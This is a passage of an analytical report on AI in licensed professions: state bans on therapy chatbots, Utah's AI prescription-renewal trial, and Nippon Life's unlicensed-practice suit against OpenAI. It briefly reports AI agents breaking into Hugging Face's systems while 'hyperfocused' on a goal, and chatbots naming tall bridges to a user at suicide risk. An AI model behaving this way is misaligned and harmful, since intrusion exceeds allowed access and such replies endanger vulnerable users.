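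Because of this gap, the laws apply most strictly to the products whose makers are most likely to have studied the risks. A company that hires psychologists, trains its model on therapeutic methods and tells users what the product is for falls under the ban, while a company that does none of this is much less likely to. The legislators' choice is understandable, because a ban on every emotional conversation would be impossible to enforce and would cover almost every chatbot.

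Some companies initially responded to the bans by blocking users in those states, while others made no changes and waited for more legal clarity. The company behind Ash, an app built for therapy, withdrew it from Illinois and urged people who tried to use it there to email their legislators, complaining that the law left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick, another company, changed its chatbot's label from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care." A new label may be enough in Tennessee, but in Illinois the service itself has to fall outside the definition of therapy.

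The companies made these changes out of caution, before any court had interpreted the laws. It is unclear what the displaced users did. Some may have found a therapist, and others may have moved to a general chatbot or stopped looking for help. Researchers could start to find out by comparing crisis calls, therapy appointments and chatbot use in Illinois and a neighboring state before and after August 2025.

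### What trials and harm studies found

The main evidence for AI therapy is a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers developed for mental health treatment. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

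These effects are large, but the trial shows only that Therabot was better than being on a waiting list, not that it was as good as a therapist. People on a waiting list also know they are missing out, which can make a treatment look better than it is. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in when a reply was unsafe, a safeguard that a consumer app may not offer.

A smaller trial from 2017 used a tougher comparison. Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a chatbot with replies people had written in advance, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, while anxiety had fallen in both groups with no clear difference. Reading material accounted for part of the benefit in this trial, and might have done so in the Therabot trial too.

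Studies of harmful replies instead measure how badly a chatbot can fail. In 2025 Jared Moore, Nick Haber and colleagues gave general models and commercial therapy bots scripted messages that a therapist should recognize as dangerous. In one, a user says he has lost his job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 meters, and some of the chatbots named some. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93 percent of the time, and the therapy bots less than 60 percent. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Passes Committee* (2026) quoted the finding that language models "express stigma" toward people with mental health conditions, and noted that families are suing AI companies over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide.

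Tests with scripted messages show that a chatbot can fail, but not how often it fails with real users, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The trials can't rule out rare disasters either. If a chatbot did serious harm to one user in a thousand, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no case at all. With a million users, the same chatbot would seriously harm about a thousand people, even if it helped most of the others.

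The evidence fits best with allowing particular products based on larger trials, then monitoring them for rare harm. It supports neither a general ban nor unsupervised release. Illinois has made such trials harder to run because its act has no exemption for research. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited one. Vermont exempts studies that an ethics board has approved, and Orrick reports that Maine exempts approved research projects and interventions that federal health agencies have authorized.

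### Chiles v. Salazar and the free-speech objection

Talk therapy is speech, which the First Amendment protects. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who had challenged a 2019 Colorado law. The law prohibited counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors, which means trying to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to conversation.

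In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado's conversion therapy law, as applied to Chiles, discriminated by viewpoint. The law let her help a gay client accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and asked only whether it was a rational means to a legitimate end. The Court held that this test was too lenient and rejected the idea that a state can turn talk into conduct by calling it treatment. It did not strike down the law. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the case returned to the appeals court, which must apply strict scrutiny. Under that test, Colorado has to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

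Several parts of the opinion would help a company that challenged a ban on AI therapy. A state can no longer defend such a ban just by calling therapy conduct. It would also have trouble claiming a long tradition of regulating talk therapy, because the Court noted that the first state bill to license counselors dates from 1976. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will weaken defenses of other laws on medical practice.

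The Illinois law differs crucially in being neutral on viewpoint. It prohibits a chatbot from giving therapy for any purpose, so a chatbot may neither affirm a client's orientation nor try to change it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting speech by content but not by viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question." In her view, medical regulation often has to refer to what practitioners say, and courts may not need to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, where there is no real risk that the state is suppressing ideas. The majority did not adopt that position, and its general rule is that restrictions based on content do get strict scrutiny, but it did not have to decide whether a viewpoint-neutral law would.

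States can also cite the Court's distinction between licensing laws, which it said traditionally set the qualifications people need before they practice, and rules that dictate what they may say afterward. A ban on unlicensed therapy resembles a rule about qualifications, but less so when applied to software, which cannot qualify under any of these statutes.

Exemptions could weaken the states' defense if a court applied strict scrutiny. In *Chiles*, Colorado conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden counselors to give, and the majority mentioned the concession. Illinois likewise lets peers and clergy offer comfort and guidance that it may forbid software to offer. A challenger would ask why the words are dangerous only when a machine produces them. Illinois could answer that a chatbot speaks to far more people and that no person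 is present to notice a crisis. Those differences are real, but the state would need evidence for them.

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which courts have not settled, as the Florida suit against Character.AI showed. A company might avoid that question by relying on its users' right to receive information. *Chiles* therefore strengthens a challenge to the broad bans but does not make success likely, and the outcome may depend on whether other justices accept Kagan's distinction.

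The Court reaffirmed that states may punish fraud, which supports the laws against false claims. But Colorado may have gone too far by forbidding a company to say that its system is equivalent to a licensed therapist, even if the company could prove it. The claim may be false of today's products, but the state would have a hard time defending the ban if a product were in fact equivalent.

The Court's decision also left malpractice liability intact. The Court contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and said that requiring this proof can leave room for protected speech. A state that made AI companies pay for proven harm would face less constitutional risk than one that banned AI therapy conversations.

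### Disclosure instead of a ban

Utah chose to let therapy chatbots operate. HB 452, which Governor Spencer Cox signed on March 25, 2025, requires them to disclose that they are not human and to protect users' health information, in the account of Quartz (2026). It also offers companies a legal defense if they keep a written policy that, among other things, involves licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and provides for testing its risks. (Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is a separate and more ambitious program.)

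The approach has a constitutional advantage. The majority in *Chiles* repeated that courts are generally more lenient with laws that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, and a notice that the user is talking to a machine is plainly factual.

However, disclosure does little to protect people from bad advice. The safe harbor proposed in New York had the same weakness. The chatbot that listed bridges for a man who had just lost his job would have been just as dangerous with a disclosure.

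The privacy duty does more, because it replaces part of what a license provides. Therapists must keep what clients tell them confidential, and users may assume that a therapy app must too. Colorado forbids companies from encouraging that belief, while Utah requires them to protect the information. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association has suggested limits on addictive design, a requirement to track and report users' suicidal thoughts, and legal protection for people who report bad practices (Fortune, 2025). None of these measures depends on whether a human would need a license to have the same conversation, so a legislature could apply them to general chatbots too.

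Nebraska's LB 525, enacted in April 2026, requires any conversational AI service to tell users that it is AI, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. It also bars the service from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, and adds a specific disclosure requirement for users who are minors. The law applies to ChatGPT whether or not the user has come for therapy.

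## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system to decide whether patients with chronic conditions can renew existing prescriptions, a decision that ordinarily only a licensed prescriber may make. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. In August a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, but the plan is to remove that check in stages. Utah permitted this without rewriting its licensing laws, by promising not to enforce some of them against Doctronic.

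### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, a temporary agreement in which a regulator suspends some rules for a supervised trial. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run such trials in any industry. Its director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the office takes applications for products that lack a "good regulatory pathway", sometimes because current law prohibits them.

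The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All the parties had signed it by October 24, 2025, although it is titled a draft. The main concession, which concerns unlicensed practice, is that the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct when its AI authorizes a renewal to a pharmacist. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules. It will not discipline the company's doctors solely for being the named prescribers on renewals that the AI decided, even if they never dealt with the patients.

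In return, Doctronic must follow a safety protocol that it wrote and the state accepted. It must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. It may not sell the data. Every month it reports how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, and any complaints or harm it knows of.

The promise covers much less than a license does. An injured patient can still sue, federal law still applies, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. In the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says that Utah has in effect given a medical license to something that is not human. He is right that Doctronic's AI can now do something that previously required a license, but it can only continue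 a treatment that someone else chose. A licensed doctor can also diagnose a new illness and choose among thousands of drugs.

### Which drugs the trial covers

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, birth control pills, and some products that hardly need a prescriber's approval, such as vitamin E and melatonin. The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

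The state also says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The list does exclude warfarin and lithium, whose doses depend on frequent blood tests, but it includes levothyroxine and metformin, which also need some monitoring. Doctors use blood tests to set the dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and metformin, a diabetes drug, can be unsafe for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Both drugs need less monitoring than warfarin, but a patient can't safely take either for years without any tests.

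### One renewal from start to finish

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) explains that a pharmacist can dispense the refills a prescription already allows, but once they run out, a prescriber has to renew the prescription. For example, a man in rural Utah who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and has no refills left would need a renewal.

A patient opens a free account on Doctronic's website, reads the required disclosures and proves his identity through an outside verification company. He then photographs his pill bottle or its label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches his. If it can't, it declines to help and gives him an address for technical support.

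Next, the system looks him up in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records, because an old bottle may show a dose that his doctor has since changed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

If the records agree, the AI asks about his health. It confirms how and why he takes amlodipine, and asks whether the drug is working, whether he has side effects, what else he takes and what he is allergic to. It also asks about new medical events and whether he has had the blood tests that patients on his drug should have. He can ask for a human doctor at any point, and the AI must hand the case to one if his answers conflict, fall outside its guidelines or suggest a complication.

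If nothing stops the renewal, the AI recommends a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. For now, a doctor has to approve the renewal before it goes to the patient's pharmacy. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced it and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Most of these safeguards protect against the wrong person getting the wrong drug. They work less well when a patient is mistaken about his own health. The man may say his blood pressure is fine because he feels fine, and nobody in this process measures it. Patients can also lie. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical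 users unlikely and that the system could not be made to dispense controlled substances.

### From full review to sampling

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases the AI handed over |

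Published accounts differ from the agreement's terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase as covering 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would take much longer. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than reviewing all of them.

Phase one was still running in August 2026, seven months after the launch. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 more months, but it is unclear whether the state has granted it.

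The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the score it needs to move to the next phase. The state has said only that the AI must first show "consistent safety". The trial therefore has no capability threshold in the strict sense of a performance level, set in advance, at which restrictions end. Officials will have to decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them, when they may face pressure from both the company and its critics.

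### What the first five months showed

Utah has published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic.

Press accounts report that when the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor agreed in 91 percent of cases. In the other 9 percent, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. Some accounts give the agreement rate as 97 percent, which counts the cases that either doctor approved. Of the cases the AI handed over, doctors thought it was right to hand over 69 percent and overly cautious in 31 percent.

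| Out of 100 requests, about | What happened |
|---|---|
| 66 | The AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed |
| 4 | The AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second doctor approved |
| 2 | The AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved it on the information available |
| 19 | The AI handed over the case and the doctor thought it was right to |
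| 9 | The AI handed over the case and the doctor thought it too cautious |

The 91 percent figure is the better guide because the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated. If a second doctor had also checked the renewals that the first approved, they might have objected to some of those too.

Utah officials draw a more favorable conclusion. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other. That may be true, but a proper test would have two doctors judge the same random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answers.

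Agreement with doctors is also weak evidence that the AI found out everything relevant, because the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI did not ask, the doctor might have approved the renewal too, and it would count as a success in the data.

Like the Therabot trial, this one is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. By about the third month, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80, at 95 percent confidence. The first two phases cover 1,250 renewals in total, assuming one per patient. If none of those had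 a serious error, the rate could still be about 1 in 400, which would mean 250 serious errors a year at 100,000 renewals a year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without a serious error.

Phase three would produce those numbers, but doctors would then check at most a tenth of the renewals. The state would depend on patients and pharmacists to notice most of the mistakes, and a patient who has a stroke may not connect it to a renewal two months earlier.

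The evidence from before the trial does not fill this gap. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. The study's authors included the company's founders, and it covered new complaints rather than long-term drugs. In March the health law scholar Michelle Mello criticized the thin evidence and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, according to a Stanford Law School summary. The state has since started an independent review. The review would be most useful if the reviewers contacted patients and checked their medical records, because another look at the AI's transcripts would miss the same kinds of problems as the first.

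There is even less evidence on whether the trial helps anyone. The state planned to measure most benefits in later phases. In the spring it had only anecdotes, such as accounts of patients who liked being able to use the service at night or in another language.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of the program only after it was running. Their medical objection was that each renewal, though it looks like paperwork, requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without that review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

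The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory.

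This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it did not address the board's main concern about renewals without a doctor's judgment, which phase three would introduce. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board in a June letter to press for continued physician oversight.

The board was also right about the process. An office that can set aside a licensing law has good reason to consult the people who administer it, if only because they know which drugs cause problems. Perrone reported in July that the five people overseeing the program were AI specialists and none was a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the board and an advisory group that includes clinicians and Mello.

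### How doctors really renew prescriptions

The board described how a careful doctor renews a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) asked in a memorandum of May 6 how renewals happen in practice. The immediate question was whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record from a regular doctor before renewing a prescription.

The office conceded that a full medical record would help. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has picked up, but a full record may also show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy, or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. Any of these could make a renewal dangerous, and a patient may not think to mention it.

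But many human prescribers don't look at this information either. In ordinary clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague may work through renewal requests with little review of recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorization. The office concluded that requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

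This comparison is fairer than the board's because not all of the trial's patients would otherwise have had a careful doctor. The office cites an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without the AI, their alternative may be a hurried telehealth renewal or no drug at all.

Still, the comparison has weaknesses, and the office admits some of them. It found little national data on how closely doctors review renewals, so it doesn't know how low the human standard is. An emergency refill covers a short gap, whereas the AI could renew a drug several times. An emergency doctor who lacks the patient's records can at least examine the patient. A history of test results also matters most for chronic disease.

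The office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their drugs as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford the drug.

The office rejected a strict requirement for records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. It argued that full records would add little safety because a doctor was checking every renewal and the riskiest drugs were already off the list. Doctors will no longer check every renewal after phase one, so the state should reconsider the requirement before phase two begins.

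The same memorandum incorporated several of the critics' points about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and send any positive answer to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids.

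These proposals are sensible but inconsistent. Ticagrelor, which prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, is on the drug list but not among the drugs that need questions about bleeding. The office proposed blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salt levels, but not for furosemide or spironolactone, which can do the same.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were limited to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The agreement had preserved patients' right to sue, but these terms could have made that right almost worthless. The board did not get the suspension it had asked for, but the trial became safer after its members and other critics spoke up. The state later reported that Doctronic's terms now clarify liability, that one drug is off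 the list and that the rules on health records are tighter.

### What federal law still controls

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe, and the agreement does not change that. This may be one reason each renewal carries a doctor's name. In phase one, the named doctor can point to an actual review. In phase three, most renewals would carry the name of a doctor who had not decided whether to issue them, and a court might not accept them as prescriptions from a licensed practitioner.

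The FDA has a separate claim to authority because it regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Congress has exempted some software that advises a health professional, if the professional can check the basis for the advice. That exemption would be hard to apply once no professional sees most cases. The FDA has nevertheless signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That signal is not an approval, and the agency could change its mind if a patient were harmed.

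Federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals in July 2026, Perrone reported. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state where it operates authorized it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized it. Doctronic has Utah's permission but would still need the FDA's.

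The bill would remove the federal barrier for all prescribing, from renewing a blood-pressure prescription to starting chemotherapy. Any distinction between the two would have to come from the state's authorization or from the use for which the FDA cleared the product. That could work well, since both regulators can set narrow conditions, but a state could also authorize far more than Utah has.

### Splitting prescribing into tasks

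Utah has treated the tasks in this table differently from one another, although the counterfactual-human test would treat them all the same way because a human needs a license for each.

| Task | Main danger | Utah's position |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a blood-pressure drug at the same dose | Missing a side effect or a treatment that no longer works | Open to Doctronic's AI |
| Renewing the blood thinner apixaban | Serious bleeding | Open, with extra questions and doctor's visits proposed |
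| Renewing flecainide | Dangerous heart rhythms | Open at first, then proposed for removal |
| Writing a first prescription for acne | A wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable drug | Open to another company's AI, under physician oversight |
| Changing a dose | Too much or too little of the drug | Closed to Doctronic's AI |
| Prescribing an opioid | Addiction and overdose | Closed to Doctronic's AI |

A license covers all of these tasks because one person does them all, and licensing a doctor separately for each drug would be impractical. Software can be approved for narrower tasks, since a company can program it to refuse any drug not on a list. The regulator can then allow the safest tasks first and remove a drug if problems appear. The dispute over flecainide shows that dividing the tasks takes clinical knowledge, because even "renewal" is too broad a category.

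Dividing the work creates a risk that rating each task separately would miss. Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in, and Mello warns that automatic renewal could cause patients to miss those visits. The man with high blood pressure may get his amlodipine safely for two years while nobody notices that he is developing diabetes. The required visits reduce this risk, but the state would have to track missed diagnoses as well as drug errors to know by how much.

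Permission for a narrow task can also widen quickly. Mello calls this "scope creep", and Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Unlike a renewal, a first prescription requires a diagnosis. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the acne trial as one of three new trials that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review.

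Acne is fairly mild, and expanding into it is defensible if Utah approves each new task on its own evidence. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that a different company's AI can diagnose a rash. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new trials have outside evaluators. The Doctronic trial lacked them when it began.

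## Legal advice and the Nippon Life suit against OpenAI

Doctronic got Utah's permission before its AI renewed any prescriptions. OpenAI has no such permission for legal work, yet people have used ChatGPT for years to understand contracts and draft court papers. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life asked a federal court in Chicago to declare that OpenAI was practicing law in Illinois without a license. The Illinois statute does not mention AI, so Nippon Life is in effect asking a judge to apply the counterfactual-human test before a legislature has written it into law.

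### What Nippon Life alleges

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA and had disability coverage through a group policy from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. Some press accounts wrongly describe her as a former employee of the insurer. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), the insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and ended her benefits in November 2021, after deciding she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a payment and gave up all claims over the policy. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, which means she could not bring it again.

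A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion under the federal rule that lets a court set aside a judgment for reasons like fraud or new evidence. In it, she argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known all the terms. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she had simply had "second thoughts".

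By the insurer's count, she also filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the closed case. She began a second lawsuit against two other companies and then added Nippon Life as a defendant. In that case, she filed 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests that the judge accept some fact without proof. In one motion, she demanded medical evidence from the insurer's lawyer, who had asked for more time after an accident, even though the judge had already granted the extension.

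One of the filings cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina. No such decision exists, but ChatGPT produced a summary when the insurer asked about it. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* calls the citation garbled, which is fairer than calling it pure invention, because the Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011 that also concerned an arbitration clause.

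Nippon Life makes three claims against OpenAI: that it induced Dela Torre to break the settlement contract, that it aided her abuse of the court process, and that it practiced law without a license. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The claims are still allegations. Nippon Life infers much of ChatGPT's role from the style of the filings, including "scales of justice" icons that also appear in ChatGPT's answers. However, Dela Torre has described ChatGPT in court papers as a tool for people in her position.

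### OpenAI's defense

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. In a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that ChatGPT is "not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were any good. In July, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that the insurer should take its complaints to Dela Torre, and that Illinois law and the litigation privilege bar the claims. That privilege protects people from being sued over what they say in court proceedings.

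Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for describing ChatGPT both as a tool that "advances access to justice" and as a program that merely predicts words. The two descriptions are compatible, because a tool can be useful without understanding what it does, as a calculator is. But the second description matters more for some claims, such as the one over the settlement contract, where Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intended the breach. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI monitors chats and trained the model to behave as it did. It also cites OpenAI's account of an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called those agents "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon Life says is hard to reconcile with mere word prediction.

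Illinois law provides that "no person" may practice law without a license, so the licensing claim does not depend on ChatGPT's legal knowledge. The rule can apply to OpenAI because a corporation is a legal person, even if its chatbot is not. In 2007 a federal appeals court in California applied that reasoning to software, holding that a company practiced law without a license when its website chose legal exemptions for people filing for bankruptcy and filled in their forms. OpenAI's better argument is that Dela Torre was practicing law for herself, as anyone may, and that ChatGPT was her equivalent of a form book. However, unlike a form book, ChatGPT can read a user's letters and propose a strategy, and the Illinois Supreme Court defines the practice of law broadly enough to include preparing court papers for others and "all advice to clients".

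As Kalish notes, the insurer relied on the Attorney Act, which is aimed at unlicensed individuals, rather than the statute that seems to fit best, a 1917 Illinois law against corporations practicing law. The insurer is also an unusual plaintiff for such a claim. In an 1841 case under the Attorney Act, the Illinois Supreme Court described the license requirement as protecting the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Here, Nippon Life was the litigant's opponent. Licensing also protects the courts from incompetent filings, but a judge could reasonably ask why an opponent should collect damages for breach of a duty owed to the courts.

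The court had not ruled on the motion to dismiss by October 9, 2026, when Kalish described the case as pending. The court could dismiss the suit on grounds such as litigation privilege, without deciding whether a chatbot can practice law.

### Information, advice and a contract

American states let anyone explain the law in general but reserve advice about a particular person's situation for lawyers. New York's highest court held in 1967 that a non-lawyer could publish *How to Avoid Probate!*, a best-selling book of forms and instructions. In 1978 Florida's supreme court let a secretary, Marilyn Brumbaugh, sell divorce forms and type in what her customers told her, but barred her from advising them on which forms they needed or how to fill them in.

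This distinction is hard to apply to software, which can move from one to the other in the same conversation. Suppose a designer earns $70,000 a year at a Chicago agency and wants to join a rival, but clause 9 of her contract forbids it for 12 months. For contracts signed in 2022 or later, Illinois generally voids such a noncompete clause if the employee's pay at signing was $75,000 a year or less. The threshold rises to $80,000 for contracts signed from January 2027. She pastes the contract into a chatbot.

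| What she asks | What the chatbot replies | Usual view of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is a noncompete clause? | A definition | Information |
| When are they valid in Illinois? | The rule on pay and dates | Information |
| What does clause 9 mean? | A paraphrase in plain English | Disputed |
| I earn $70,000. Does it bind me? | No, the clause is void | Advice |
| Can you write to my employer? | A letter asserting that the clause is void | Advice and drafting |

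The fourth reply adds very little to the second. Anyone who knows the rule can compare it with her own salary, so a chatbot that gave only information would mainly fail the users who most needed help making that comparison.

The case for the distinction is stronger than this suggests, because the last step is also where missing facts cause errors. The designer may have earned $78,000 when she signed and taken a pay cut since. The contract may choose another state's law. It may also forbid her to approach the agency's clients, which Illinois allows at a much lower salary, so she could be free to take the job and still be sued for bringing a client along. A lawyer would ask about all of this, but the Berkeley audit found that chatbots often failed to ask for such facts.

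But general information can mislead her just as badly. If the chatbot gives the $75,000 figure and leaves out that it applies to her pay at signing, she may reach the wrong answer by herself, and providing that incomplete information doesn't require a license. The distinction between information and advice depends on who did the reasoning, which is only loosely related to how likely the answer is to be wrong.

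Eran Kahana, a lawyer who advises Stanford's AI law society, thinks developers should build that line into the product. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, he calls it an "uncrossable threshold" and argues that neither accuracy nor disclaimers excuse a system that crosses it. He thinks OpenAI is at fault for building a system that does not refuse. His approach would give developers a definite rule to design for, but ChatGPT would have to refuse the designer's fourth question even when it could answer correctly.

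In Texas, by contrast, the legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer. It acted within months of a 1999 ruling by a federal judge that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal forms, amounted to the unauthorized practice of law. An appeals court then lifted the judge's ban on the program. The exemption contradicts the counterfactual-human test, because a person who did the same work would still need a license even after giving the same notice.

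Dela Torre's case does not fit the distinction neatly. Pierga (2026) argues in *GPT, Esquire* that a human who had done what ChatGPT allegedly did would probably have been practicing law, because the help was personal to her, she relied on it, and it included drafting her papers. That seems right about the motions. But the reply that led her to dismiss her lawyers was about whether one of them was manipulating her. A friend could have told her the same thing without a license, and that reply may have done more harm than any of the legal arguments that followed.

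### What OpenAI's own rule covers

OpenAI imposes its own licensing rule on customers by contract. Its October 29, 2025 policy update prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Many users thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions.

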